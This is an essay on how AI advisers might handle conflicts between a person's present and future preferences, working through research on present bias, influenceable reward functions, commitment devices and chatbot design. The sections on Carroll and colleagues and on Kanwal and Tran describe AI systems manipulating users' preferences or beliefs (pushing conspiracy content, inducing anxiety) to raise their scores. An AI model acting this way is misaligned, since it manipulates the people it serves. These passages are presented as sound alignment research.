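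The adviser shouldn't just count the pieces of evidence on each side. When Ana saves a documentary and says that she would ideally watch it, both may reflect how she likes to see herself, in which case the second adds little to the first. Even the first is weak evidence if people who only like the idea of documentaries save them nearly as often as people who really value them. Suppose the rates are 60 per cent and 80 per cent. After seeing Ana save one, an adviser that started with even odds would be 57 per cent confident that she really values them.

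An unprompted return would be more informative. If 40 per cent of the first group go back to a saved documentary within a week and only 10 per cent of the second group do, seeing Ana return would raise the adviser's confidence to 84 per cent. If she didn't return, it would fall only to 47 per cent, because most people who value documentaries don't go back to them within a week either.

The adviser could then look for situations where the explanations predict different behaviour. If Ana watches documentaries happily on trains, she probably values them but has trouble starting one at home. If she gives up after twenty minutes wherever she is, she may only like the idea of watching them.

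Ana's answers may also all be true. She may enjoy comedies more and still think that documentaries are a better use of her time, in which case better measurement won't remove the conflict. But the adviser can draw some conclusions without resolving it. In the news experiment, a random article did worse than either kind of personalised recommendation on every measure. If Ana ends most evenings with an hour of clips that she didn't plan to watch, doesn't much enjoy and never goes back to, the adviser can be fairly confident that she would rather do without them.

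## Whose judgement should count when present and future selves disagree?

An adviser could know all of Ana's preferences and still not know which to serve. Yesterday she valued writing tonight's report at 1.4 units and put it in her calendar. Tonight she values it at −1 and would rather watch television. Both figures are accurate, so the adviser needs a rule for choosing between them. Economists and philosophers have proposed rules that lead to different choices even in this case.

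### Taking out the present bias

Under the long-run criterion, the adviser sets beta to 1, finds that the report is worth 10 − 8 = 2, and helps Ana write it. The case for doing so is that her objection lasts for one evening and has nothing to do with the report itself. On any earlier day she is in favour of writing it tonight. Even now, she would accept a rule that made her write this report and a similar one in each of the next 49 weeks, because she values that at −1 + 49 × 1.4 = 67.6. (She would like the rule slightly better if it started next week.)

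But the criterion treats present bias as an error, and it may not be one. If Gul and Pesendorfer are right about the strain of resisting, Ana would be worse off fighting the urge all evening than skipping the report. The long-run figure would still be 2, because it leaves out the strain.

### Improvements that none of her choices contradict

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes, roughly, that one option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. This standard doesn't require deciding which choices are errors. The paper shows that any standard that ranks more options must sometimes overrule a choice.

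Yesterday Ana chose to write the report, but tonight she chooses to skip it, so neither option counts as better. The same is true of every report she plans to write and then skips, and those are the ones she needs help with.

That is still of some use to an adviser. Suppose the adviser offers the outline that cuts the effort to 6.5. Ana values writing with the outline at 0.5 tonight, and yesterday she would have valued it at 0.7 × (10 − 6.5) = 2.45. She would prefer it to skipping at both times, so the outline counts as an improvement. A penalty of 1.1 for skipping doesn't, because tonight she would rather be free to skip.

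*Behavioral Welfare Economics* defends this approach because it needs no unverifiable assumptions about the aims behind choices. That is an advantage when many different aims can explain the same behaviour, but the approach leaves most hard cases undecided. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their standard can't rank everything and suggest refining it. One natural refinement is to ignore choices that people make while misinformed. Ana isn't misinformed tonight, so ignoring her choice would mean deciding that present bias is an error after all.

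### What she thinks on reflection

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1971 that people have wants about their own wants. A smoker may crave a cigarette and wish the craving didn't move them to smoke. Ana may want to watch television tonight but not want that desire to decide her evening. If so, skipping her writing is a lapse by her own standards, and the adviser should help her write. If she is content to be someone who takes the odd evening off, the adviser should leave her alone.

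Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, applies a similar test to nudges, which are policies that steer people while leaving them free to choose. He thinks nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves", much as a GPS helps drivers reach a destination they have picked. He also points out that people can choose whether to make a decision themselves. If Ana would rather not decide every evening, an adviser that decided for her on weeknights would respect her wishes.

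This rule leaves the decision with Ana instead of an economist, but her considered judgement also depends on when she makes it. At breakfast she may disown her wish to watch television in the evening, then defend it at nine that night. It also isn't obvious why a desire about her desires should carry more authority than an ordinary one. Ana may have picked up her desire not to want television from a parent who thought resting was lazy.

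Her judgement afterwards may not settle the disagreement, even though by then she knows what the evening was like. Effort can seem smaller once it is over, and an adviser that served only people's later judgement would then push them much too hard.

### Striking a bargain

An adviser could instead look for a compromise between what Ana wanted yesterday and what she wants tonight. Suppose she was saving a film worth 4 units for tomorrow. If she watches it tonight after finishing the report, she gains 4 − 0.7 × 4 = 1.2 by tonight's valuation, which outweighs the −1. From the long-run perspective she loses nothing, because she sees the film either way. Both yesterday and tonight, she would prefer this plan to skipping the report and keeping the film for tomorrow. But tonight she would most like to watch the film and skip the report, so somebody has to withhold the film until she has finished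 the report.

When there is no such deal, the adviser has to weigh the two views, and it is hard to say how much weight each should get. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, note that people dispute whether valuations made at different times can be compared at all. They also note that a person's selves might vote strategically. Once Ana knows that the adviser averages the two views, she has a reason to exaggerate tonight and say that writing the report would be torture.

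Armstrong looked for a compromise in his model of someone with a long-term reward and a short-term one that fades faster with delay. The long-run criterion can't help this person, because the model has no beta to correct. The adviser could freeze the person's weights on the day they set it up. But if effort loses half its weight with each day of delay and the benefit loses a quarter, the effort soon hardly counts. An adviser that Ana set up a week ago would treat tonight's 8 units of effort as 8 × 0.5⁷, or about 0.06. It would have her spend the evening on a report worth as little as 0.63 units.

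Making both rewards fade at the same rate has the opposite result. If both lost a quarter of their value per day, the report would be worth 7.5 − 8 = −0.5 tonight, and it would have seemed like a bad idea yesterday too. Ana would be consistent, but only because she no longer planned to write reports like this one.

Armstrong also considers starting from how people see their own lives. If Ana thinks of her evenings off as a sin, the adviser can freeze the weights and largely eliminate those evenings. If she thinks of them as a quirk, it should keep roughly her usual mix of work and rest but arrange it better, so that she writes the reports that matter most and rests when she is most tired. If she thinks of them as an indulgence, she might have slightly fewer. This approach seems closest to how a sensible friend would help. But it builds on existing habits, so someone who loses six evenings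 a week to scrolling would get an adviser that protected most of them. The person can avoid that by calling the scrolling a sin, but then the adviser is again relying on their considered judgement.

### Is there a consistent person underneath?

The long-run criterion treats Ana as a patient person with a defect. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to this way of thinking in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. Economists who practise preference purification treat departures from standard rationality as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante and colleagues argue that this approach assumes an inner rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell.

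Suppose Ana chooses whichever option the adviser lists first, the report or the film. By reasoning better, she could learn that the order doesn't matter, but not which option to choose, and there may be no underlying preference for the adviser to find. Thoma (2020) calls the critique powerful and asks how economists can still avoid paternalism when people's choices change with seemingly irrelevant circumstances.

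Not everyone who corrects for mistakes accepts the description. In *On the Econ within* (2016), Infante and colleagues concede that the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who had criticised their paper, doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. *The econ within or the econ above* argues that purification can do without an inner agent if it relies on structural rationality (roughly, whether a person's attitudes fit together) instead of on how the person reasons. That answers the psychological objection, but it doesn't tell the adviser what to do tonight, because Ana's attitudes would fit together equally well whether she wrote the report or stopped planning to.

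The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman see no reason why the patient self should outrank the impatient one, and their objection would hold even if everyone agreed about what Ana wants at each moment. A conflict between two preferences doesn't show which one is mistaken, and Ana was calm yesterday partly because she wasn't about to do 8 units of work. Sunstein reports a related argument that what outsiders call present bias may just be a liking for brownies and fudge.

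Calmness does seem a weak reason to give one self authority over another. A better reply is that Ana herself may take a side. If she disowns the wish to skip whenever she isn't feeling it, and even tonight would accept the rule covering all 50 reports, the adviser can rely on Ana's own judgement. If she doesn't take a side, I think Rizzo and Whitman's objection succeeds, and the adviser shouldn't press her.

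An adviser can't avoid the problem by doing nothing, either. Sunstein points out that options always have to be arranged somehow, and an adviser has to list the report and the film in some order.

### When the values themselves change

Ana wants the same things on both days but weighs them differently. Dan, a medical student, comes to care about different things. At 19 he valued a career in medicine at 10 and one in teaching at 4. At 21 he values medicine at 3 and teaching at 8. He has learned nothing new about either job, and he is patient at both ages.

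| Rule | Ana's report | Dan's career |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run criterion | write it | no answer, because there is no present bias to remove |
| Bernheim and Rangel's standard | no answer, unless the adviser can make the work easier | no answer |
| Considered judgement | write it, if she disowns the wish to skip | teach, if he stands by the change |
| Later judgement | write it, along with reports that aren't worth the effort | either, if he would grow to like whichever he did |
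| Weights frozen when the adviser is set up | write it, if that was before tonight | medicine, if that was at 19 |
| Weighted average | write it, if the long-run figure gets more than a third of the weight | medicine, if his view at 19 gets more than about 45 per cent |

Most people would give Ana's earlier view more weight than Dan's. One reason is that her wish to skip will be gone by the morning, when she will be planning the next report, whereas Dan's interest in medicine may never return. How long a change of mind lasts is only a rough guide, since a miserable winter could put Dan off medicine for months without changing what he would want afterwards.

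Compromise can also work better for Dan than it does in the table. If he would have rated teaching anatomy 7 at both ages, that job has the highest weighted average whenever his view at 19 gets between 25 and 57 per cent of the weight.

His later judgement is the least helpful guide. Whether he stays in medicine or leaves to teach, he may come to value that career at 9 and be glad he chose it. An adviser that can influence which of these happens can therefore earn his approval either way.

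### An adviser that can change what people want

Carroll and colleagues study this problem with what they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses one fixed reward function to score every step. In their version, the person has a cognitive state, which includes their mood, beliefs and preferences. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, which can score any step, even one taken while the person is in a different state. The AI's actions can change both the situation and the cognitive state.

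Sometimes one course of action is best under every reward function the person could come to have. When no course of action is best under all of them, the designer must decide whose scores the AI should add up.

In one of their examples, which resembles Ana's evening, Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores being nudged at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge makes her energised, and she then scores being nudged at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. If the trainer then leaves her alone, she becomes tired again.

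Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what each would have the trainer do over three steps, starting when Diana is tired.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What the trainer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Diana's at each step | nudges | rewards changing people so that they give higher scores |
| Final reward | Diana's at the end | nudges | ignores every earlier objection |
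| Initial reward | Diana's at the start | leaves her alone | can hold people to wishes they have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | those she would have had without the AI | leaves her alone | gives no credit for improvements the AI brings about |
| Constrained real-time reward | Diana's at each step, but the AI may not alter how she changes | leaves her alone | often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Diana's now, looking one step ahead | leaves her alone | misses delayed harms and benefits |
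| Privileged reward | those of one chosen state | depends on the state | somebody has to choose the state |
| ParetoUD | all of them, and none may be lower than with inaction | leaves her alone | often allows only inaction |

How far ahead the AI plans can change the result. With real-time reward over two steps, nudging Diana scores −100 + 100 = 0, while leaving her alone scores 20. Over three steps, nudging scores 100 and leaving her alone scores 30. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a simple class of cases with two reward functions, in which the person can't change back. In these cases, an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the person's average score could be higher after it than it could ever be without it.

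Planning only one step ahead prevents this kind of slow influence but not clickbait, which scores well immediately and loses the user's trust later.

Nudging Diana may well be right. But Carroll and colleagues give another example with exactly the same numbers, in which an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories and make him want more of them. Many people would approve of the trainer nudging Diana but object to the AI changing Bob in this way. Because the two problems are mathematically identical, any formula that uses only the scores must give the same answer for both.

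Serving the person's original wishes isn't safe either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An AI that maximises initial reward encourages him to pursue it. He then hates the life and scores each further step at −10, but the AI keeps encouraging him. An adviser that Dan set up at 19 could keep him in medicine in the same way.

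Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, is similar to Bernheim and Rangel's standard. The AI may act only if the result is at least as good as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the actions that pass, it picks one for which no alternative is better under one reward function without being worse under another. The outline for Ana's report would pass, because it leaves her better off by both yesterday's valuation and tonight's. Nudging Diana fails, because she objects to it while she is tired.

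Influence can be bad even when approval is unanimous. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI can get him to two by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. ParetoUD allows this, even though Charlie's score for his own situation falls from −1 to −5 because he is now anxious and still missing his target. None of the reward functions penalises raising his anxiety, because each one treats his level of anxiety as fixed.

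These small invented cases show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. They also assume that the AI knows every reward function and how each action would change the person, which no real adviser does. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved the problem. Developers already choose an objective by default when they train a system. Carroll and colleagues argue that training recommender systems with reinforcement learning comes closest to optimising real-time reward, and that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles optimising final reward.

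### Limits on how an AI may change someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper, start from the view that AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want. They represent a person's preferences in layers, from momentary wants through goals and identity to values, and they model beliefs separately. The AI pursues its best estimate of the person's well-being within five limits:

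- it must not cause too much conflict between the layers;
- the person must not be too dissatisfied with the course of events when they judge it at the end;
- their preferences must not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as no intervention or, in education, a human tutor;
- errors in the factual beliefs behind their preferences must not be expected to grow;
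- the less certain the AI is about what they want, the more it should keep their options open.

The limit on false beliefs rules out some actions that ParetoUD would allow. For example, the AI would break this limit if it frightened Charlie by exaggerating the danger of dehydration, even if every one of his reward functions approved of the result.

The other limits are harder to apply. Ana's layers conflict when she wants both to rest and to do well at work. The adviser could reduce that conflict by helping her finish the report early or by talking her out of her ambition, and the formula measures only how much conflict is left. The judgement at the end has the same weakness as final reward, so the limit on how far preferences may move matters a great deal. Kanwal and Tran leave open how large that limit should be. They also accept that comparing people with how they would have developed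 without intervention is a poor test in cases such as addiction, where that path is itself harmful.

Kanwal and Tran slightly overstate their criticism of Carroll and colleagues. They say that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction because inaction always passes its test. But an AI following ParetoUD settles for inaction only when it can't find an improvement that also passes, and in Charlie's case it found one. Kanwal and Tran describe their own proposal as a sketch and don't test it.

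The advice to keep options open is the easiest part to apply now. If the adviser can't tell whether Dan's enthusiasm for teaching will last, it could help him arrange a year's leave from medical school and some classroom work before he gives up his place.

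## What should an AI adviser do at the moment of temptation?

At nine in the evening, Ana closes her unfinished report and asks her adviser to put on a television programme. Even if the adviser has good reason to think she would stand by yesterday's plan to write, it still has to decide how hard to press her. It could only mention a fact, or it could make the decision for her.

The table orders seven possible actions by how much they constrain Ana. The last column shows how much she loses from each action if the client called this afternoon to postpone the project and the adviser doesn't know. In that case she is right to stop, because finishing tonight would leave her 3 units worse off.

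| Action | What the adviser does | What it must know | Cost if the client has postponed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | tells her something new about the report | a relevant fact that she doesn't know | almost nothing |
| Remind | mentions that she planned to write tonight | the plan and the reason for it | almost nothing |
| Ask | asks what has changed since yesterday | whether to believe the answer | a few seconds |
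| Delay | starts the programme in half an hour | what tempts her and how long a wait she needs | half an hour's wait |
| Attach a cost | charges her 1.1 units for skipping | how strong her present bias is | 1.1 units |
| Refuse | keeps the television locked until she finishes | that she has no good reason to skip | 3 units |
| Act in her place | turns down a friend's invitation in her name | nearly everything she would have considered | an evening with the friend |

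### What each action can change

Information helps only if the person doesn't already have it. Ana already knows that the report is worth 10, so hearing it again leaves the value of writing at −1. If the adviser tells her about an email in which the client offers more work for prompt delivery, the benefit might rise to 12, and writing becomes worth 0.7 × 12 − 8 = 0.4. Cara, who always underestimates the effort her reports take, needs information a day earlier, when she is planning. If she hears then that her last five reports each took 11 units of effort, she can leave this one out of her calendar.

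Repeating tonight's calendar entry won't help Ana, because she hasn't forgotten her plan. If she follows a personal rule about weeknights, the adviser would do better to mention that she has kept it for four weeks.

An adviser can learn something by asking a question. With a 30 per cent chance that the client has postponed, an ordinary lock is worth 0.5 to Ana from the long-run perspective. A lock that opens when she says the client has postponed is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, so the question adds 0.9. That assumes she answers honestly, but tonight she would be 1 unit better off if she lied. The adviser could ask to see the client's message, but some good reasons for stopping don't come with a message.

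Delay lowers the value Ana puts on the temptation and leaves the value of the report unchanged. Suppose only 4 of her 8 units of effort are toil, and the other 4 are the pleasure of the programme she would miss. If the programme can start at once, watching is worth 4 and writing is worth 0.7 × 10 − 4 = 3. If it can't start for half an hour, and half an hour is long enough to feel like "later", watching is worth only 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, so she writes. The wait has to begin again each time she returns to the report, or she will work for half an hour and then stop. Nobody knows how long the wait should be for a particular person, and the hour that Imas, Kuhn and Mironova gave people to think is a large part of an evening.

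A penalty of 1.1 units for skipping is enough to get Ana to write, but still lets her skip. If the client has postponed, she takes the penalty and watches television, which is better than losing 3 on a report nobody needs yet. With the same 30 per cent chance of postponement, the penalty is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1.1 = 1.07, about twice as much as the lock. But the adviser has to set the right amount, and people who set their own penalties often get it wrong.

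The effect of a refusal depends on whether Ana can turn the television on without the adviser. If the adviser only declines to start the programme, she can find the remote control and start it herself. If the bother of doing so amounts to 0.5 units, the refusal is a penalty of 0.5, which is too small to change her mind. If the adviser controls the only way to turn the television on, the refusal is a lock that prevents her from watching.

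An adviser that acts in Ana's place constrains her most when she hasn't asked it to, as with the invitation she never saw. When she does ask, it may not constrain her at all. Suppose the adviser writes the report and she spends 1 unit of effort checking it. The report is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to her tonight, and her self-control problem disappears.

But suppose the report is coursework, and 8 of its 10 units of benefit come from what she would learn by writing it. Having the adviser write it is then worth 0.7 × 2 − 1 = 0.4 tonight, so she accepts. The adviser's offer is now itself a temptation, because from the long-run perspective accepting it is worth only 2 − 1 = 1, compared with 2 for writing the report herself.

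### How sure the adviser has to be

How confident the adviser should be before it acts depends on the action. A lock gains Ana 2 units if nothing has changed and loses her 3 if the client has postponed, so it does more good than harm only if the adviser is more than 60 per cent sure that nothing has changed. For the charge of 1.1, the threshold is only about 35 per cent. A question that takes a few seconds is worth asking even if the adviser thinks Ana is probably right to stop.

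The thresholds depend on the stakes as well as the action. If the report were due at midnight and worth 30, Ana would write it unaided. If it were worth 9, the lock would gain her only 1 unit when nothing had changed, so the adviser would have to be 75 per cent sure that nothing had.

It may also make sense for the adviser to try the actions in order and stop at the first one that works. It would ask before charging, for example, because the answer may make the charge unnecessary. But a person can tire of being informed, reminded and questioned every night before the adviser acts. Someone who has already used a lock and asked for it again might reasonably want the adviser to go straight to the lock.

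### Leaving the choice with the person

In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) proposes AI-powered "choice engines" to help consumers choose better. He starts from internalities, the costs that people impose on their future selves because of poor information or behavioural biases. He thinks choice engines might save people a good deal of money and time and make them healthier and safer. Because people care about different things, he wants the engines to be highly personalised and to leave people a lot of freedom.

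Suppose a shopper is choosing between two fridges, one of which costs £100 more but saves £120 in electricity over ten years. A shopper with a beta of 0.7 values that saving at only £84, so they pick the cheaper fridge. The £20 they lose over the ten years is the internality. If they didn't know about the saving, an engine could help by displaying it. If they knew and still preferred the cheaper fridge, the engine could list the efficient one first, with both still on sale.

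For Ana, a choice engine might list the report above the television and show what each choice would mean for tomorrow. These are the mildest actions in the table. They work best when people are making a one-time decision and lack a relevant fact, but Ana faces this decision most weeks and already has all the facts.

Sunstein (2025), in *Brave New World?*, allows more force when a choice harms other people. He imagines choice engines, authorised or even required by law, that might "nudge or require" consumers to consider that harm. He still insists on a high degree of freedom of choice, and he wants legal safeguards because an engine could be biased or serve someone other than the consumer.

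Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) covers a wider range of tools, starting with a recommender that would learn from ratings people give a few days after reading or watching something. It would also learn when they would rather have taken a nap, done some chores or gone for a walk, and how best to suggest those alternatives. A user could ask it for something "light but not mindless", which would suit Ana on an evening when she has decided to rest.

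Another of the sketches, which Forethought calls reflection scaffolding, is a coach that mostly asks questions and lets the user do the talking. It would help people distinguish what they want from what they think they should want. This is useful well before the moment of temptation. If Ana discovers on a Sunday afternoon that she plans reports mainly because her father disapproved of resting, the adviser has less reason to press her on Tuesday.

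The sketch closest to Ana's problem is the "guardian angel", which would watch a person's messages, documents, calendar and earlier commitments and look for signs of a "hot state", such as tiredness or hurry, in which people tend to decide badly. Depending on how serious the problem seemed, it could do nothing, show a small visual cue, ask a gentle question, give a detailed warning or, if the user had enabled this, alert someone they trust. It would also offer one-click alternatives, such as putting off the decision or asking for a second opinion.

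Forethought wants these tools to leave people with real choices, and calls related tools that constrain or manipulate people "fallen angels". The boundary is not that clear, because a guardian angel can also constrain people. If it tells Ana's sister that Ana has skipped another report, Ana's embarrassment is a penalty, and it might easily exceed 1 unit. Ana may welcome that if she set it up herself, which would make it an ordinary commitment device. The important distinction is therefore whether she chose the constraint and can still change it.

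Forethought also expects that people won't put up with a guardian angel until it is very reliable. A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose Ana lapses on 10 evenings in 100, and the system notices 9 of them but also raises a false alarm on 9 of the other 90. Half of its warnings would be wrong, even though it judges nine evenings in ten correctly. At that rate, a small visual cue would do little harm, but a message to her sister would cause trouble about as often as it helped.

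Forethought suggests starting with something narrower, such as an email plugin that detects an angry message and offers to hold it for a while. This is a good use of delay because the wait does little harm and an angry email is easier to recognise than a lapse. The adviser would find it harder to tell when Ana's television watching is a lapse, since on most evenings there is nothing wrong with it.

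### Taking part of the decision over

Overlord, the round-the-clock monitor mentioned at the start, belongs further down the table. The AI's proposed share of control, 5 to 10 per cent, would be 48 to 96 minutes of a 16-hour day. Even that small share could matter a lot, because the AI would use it when the person was most likely to give in. If Ana makes one contested choice a day, at nine in the evening, the AI could decide all of them without coming close to its limit.

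Users would set their own rules. Someone could have the system charge them ten cents for every minute they stay in bed after seven, or allow them a minute of Instagram for each repetition of an exercise. To enforce the rules, the system would combine data such as location and card payments. A person trying to stop drinking who spends $9 in a bar on a Friday night would appear to have bought a drink, but they might have bought a sandwich. That mistake would do less harm if the adviser only asked a question than if it called the person's mother.

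The AI would go by what the person would want 24 hours later. This gives the right answer for Ana, but if Ben has half forgotten by then how tiring the work is, the AI will push him too hard.

Another proposal, also called a "guardian angel", would let an AI act for people much more widely. Gwern Branwen's *Guardian Angels* (2026) describes a personal language model that imitates one user's values, preferences and personality. The model would train on everything available about the user, including emails and chat logs, and would keep training as they used it. It would then do work and make decisions that the user would recognise as better versions of their own. Branwen mainly aims for productivity and protection from scams and hacking.

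The model would send its user a question when it was uncertain what they wanted. Training several versions and checking whether they choose different next actions is one way to detect this uncertainty. The model would learn from each answer, so the questions would gradually fall to a few hard ones a day. Branwen counts every interruption against the model but doesn't aim for zero, because a model that never sends questions is either overconfident or serving someone else. Under Branwen's design target, a useful version would cost more than $1,000 a month in mid-2026.

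Imitating Ana accurately is a problem for self-control because it includes imitating her lapses. The model doesn't get tired, so it could write the report for her. But if a friend suggested a film, it would accept because she usually does. Asking her wouldn't solve this, because her answer depends on the time of day. If she is asked three times in the evening for every time at breakfast, three quarters of her answers will favour the film.

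Two principles from Branwen could help. A guardian angel's guidance should always derive from its user, and it should help users develop their ideals instead of settling for the preferences they happen to have. A lock that Ana devised would satisfy the first principle, but one that the model devised for her own good would not. The second gives the model a reason to put more weight on what she says at breakfast, if she regards finishing reports as part of the person she wants to become. If she doesn't, the model should presumably accept her choice to watch the film. In summer 2026 Branwen was exploring a prototype based on an archive of Branwen's own writing that includes over a million chat messages.

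### Changing the route instead of the person

All of these proposals deal with one moment at a time. A long project has many, and an adviser may be able to arrange the work so that fewer of them are tempting. In 2014, Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren modeled such a project as a network of points joined by links. Each point is a stage of progress, and each link is a task that takes a known amount of effort. The person moves along the links from start to finish.

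At each point, the person adds up the effort required by each remaining route, counting the next task in full and multiplying all later ones by beta. They start on the route with the lowest total and recalculate at the next point. If even the lowest total is more than beta times the reward for finishing, they give up.

*How to Guide a Present-Biased Agent Through Prescribed Tasks?* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctoral student with a beta of one third and a reward of 24 for finishing. While she is working, she values that reward at only 8, so she gives up if the remaining effort ever seems greater than 8. She can take one of three routes, A, B or C. All three start with the same task, and B and C also share the second.

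| Route | Task costs | True total | Seen from the start | Seen after the first task | Seen after the second task of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 2, 2, 2 | 12 | 8 | 3⅓ | – |
| B | 6, 1, 6 | 13 | 8⅓ | 3 | 6 |
| C | 6, 1, 3, 7 | 17 | 9⅔ | 4⅓ | 5⅓ |

She starts on A, switches to B after the first task because its next step is easy, then switches to C to put off the task that takes 6 units of effort. She makes each switch to save a little effort now, but by the time she finishes she has used 17 units instead of 12.

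Her supervisor would like her to do the last task on route B, which interests him most. He removes the 3-unit task that leads from B to C. She still starts, because A looks like 8. After the first task she switches to B, and this time she has to stay on it. If he removed the other two routes entirely, she would never begin, because B alone looks like 8⅓ from the start.

The supervisor's solution works only because the student doesn't foresee her change of mind. Route A gets her started, although she will never finish it. Her total cost is 13, which is less than 17 but 1 more than she originally planned. If she were designing the project for herself, she could remove the task costing 1 that leads away from route A. She would then follow A to the end, at a total cost of 12. Both solutions remove a single task, but they serve different people's goals.

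The same is true of the general problem that Belova and colleagues study. A designer chooses some tasks that the person must do, without giving the person a say, and then asks whether removing at most k other tasks will make the person complete all the chosen ones.

Finding a solution can also be hard. The obvious method is to try every set of up to k tasks and work out what the person would do each time. If k is 5, there are about 75 million sets of exactly five among 100 tasks, and about 8 trillion among 1,000. Belova and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no method can avoid this kind of growth in general, even when the designer prescribes only one task. The result holds for any beta up to 1, so people without present bias are just as hard to steer. The problem stays hard even when all the tasks but one have a cost of 1.

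Some projects are easier. Belova and colleagues give efficient methods for small k when no route has many steps, and for networks with few places where routes part and meet again. Ana's report probably has both features. It might have an outline, a draft and a revision, with a few ways to waste time in between, so a computer could check every arrangement almost instantly.

The designer can also add tasks instead of removing them, for example a shortcut that makes the rest of the project look less daunting. This too is hard in general, even when the designer has fixed the sequence of tasks. But Belova and colleagues find an efficient method for when the added tasks are suitably separate.

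A personal adviser may find it harder to get accurate numbers than to do the calculation. A small error in estimating someone's present bias can turn a plan that works into one that fails completely. In the example, if beta were 0.3 instead of one third, route A would look like 6 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.8 from the start, and the student would give up at anything above 0.3 × 24 = 7.2. She would never begin, whichever task the supervisor removed.

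### What general assistants are told to do

Many people will take their evening dilemmas to a general chatbot instead of a specialised adviser. The developer's rules then determine whether the chatbot asks Ana about her plan or just helps her abandon it.

Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants them to behave. It covers the general-access models and may not fully fit specialised ones. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to balance a user's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing.

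Claude should give weight to "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests" without being paternalistic, and should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to encourage people to rely on it when this isn't in their interest, but accepts reliance if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve.

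If Ana has said that she wants to become a better writer, Claude has a reason to help her draft her coursework report instead of writing it for her.

What Claude should do is less clear if she told it yesterday not to let her put off the report, but tonight asks it to email the client for an extension. Her immediate desire is to send the email, but her final goal may be to finish the report. Respecting her autonomy could mean following tonight's request or yesterday's instruction, since both are her decisions about her own life, and the passage on helpfulness doesn't rank the two.

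One of Anthropic's examples suggests a moderate answer. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can say so but should then try to do it the user's way. By analogy, Claude would remind Ana of yesterday's instruction, perhaps ask what had changed, and write the email if she still wanted it. This goes no further than the third action in the table. Unlike the programmer, though, Ana had asked Claude to hold out against her.

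OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025) has the same purpose for the models behind ChatGPT, which the company aims to make "aligned with the needs of users and developers". *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, a later explanation by OpenAI, describes it as a framework for how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts and "respect user freedom". These aims also fit both answers. Ana needs the report written but would like the evening off, and yesterday she freely chose to limit her options tonight.

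Anthropic's rules do offer a way to hold someone to a resolution. They distinguish users from operators, the companies or individuals who build something on Claude and write its standing instructions. Operators can stop users from changing some of Claude's behaviour, although users keep certain protections that no operator can remove. One person can be both, so Ana could have built a small adviser yesterday and, as its operator, instructed it to refuse requests for an extension. She would then have only a user's permissions when she asked for one tonight.

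She could also open the settings tonight and delete the instruction, so its wording would matter less than a wait before changes take effect. To keep herself from deleting it, she would have to give a friend the password or choose a service that delays changes until the next day, as the phone limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment did.

Developers of specialised advisers can write a clearer rule. Both companies let anyone adapt their documents, and OpenAI has also released the prompts it uses to test models against its rules. A sensible rule would have the adviser ask Ana, when she makes a resolution, what it should do if she later wants to drop it. She might choose to be asked a single question, to wait half an hour or to pay a charge, and she could name the exceptions she can foresee, such as a call from the client. Ana may still object tonight, but the adviser would at least be following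 the instructions she gave for this situation.

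## Do today's AI tools help people keep to their plans?

Before an adviser can follow instructions that Ana gives in advance, she has to make a clear plan. Chatbots can already help people make clear plans, but there is much less evidence that people then follow them. There is also some evidence that ordinary AI assistants make people worse at working alone.

### Writing a better plan

Schimpf, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, tested which kinds of help improve a plan. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.) They asked 543 people in Britain to set a personal goal, such as running a marathon or learning Python, and gave each person one of five chatbots at random:

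- the control bot explained what makes a good goal and a good plan, then recorded the person's answers;
- the guidance bot went through the same task one step at a time, using fixed messages and no LLM;
- the suggestion bot added examples tailored to the person's goal;
- the feedback bot gave guidance, checked each answer and asked again if something was missing;
- the full bot combined guidance, suggestions and feedback.

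Each person also wrote an if-then plan that tied an action to a cue. For example, Ana might plan to open her report as soon as she has cleared away dinner. If she wrote only "this evening", the feedback bot would ask for a more specific cue.

Two coders scored how specific each goal was and how complete each plan was, both from 0 to 4. Participants rated their commitment on a five-point scale and their intention to act on a longer one.

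| Average score | Control | Guidance | Suggestions | Feedback | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific goal | 2.15 | 2.74 | 2.63 | 3.41 | 3.62 |
| Complete plan | 0.85 | 2.11 | 1.79 | 3.29 | 3.24 |
| Commitment | 4.22 | 4.06 | 3.93 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Intention to act | 5.87 | 5.56 | 5.52 | 5.36 | 5.22 |

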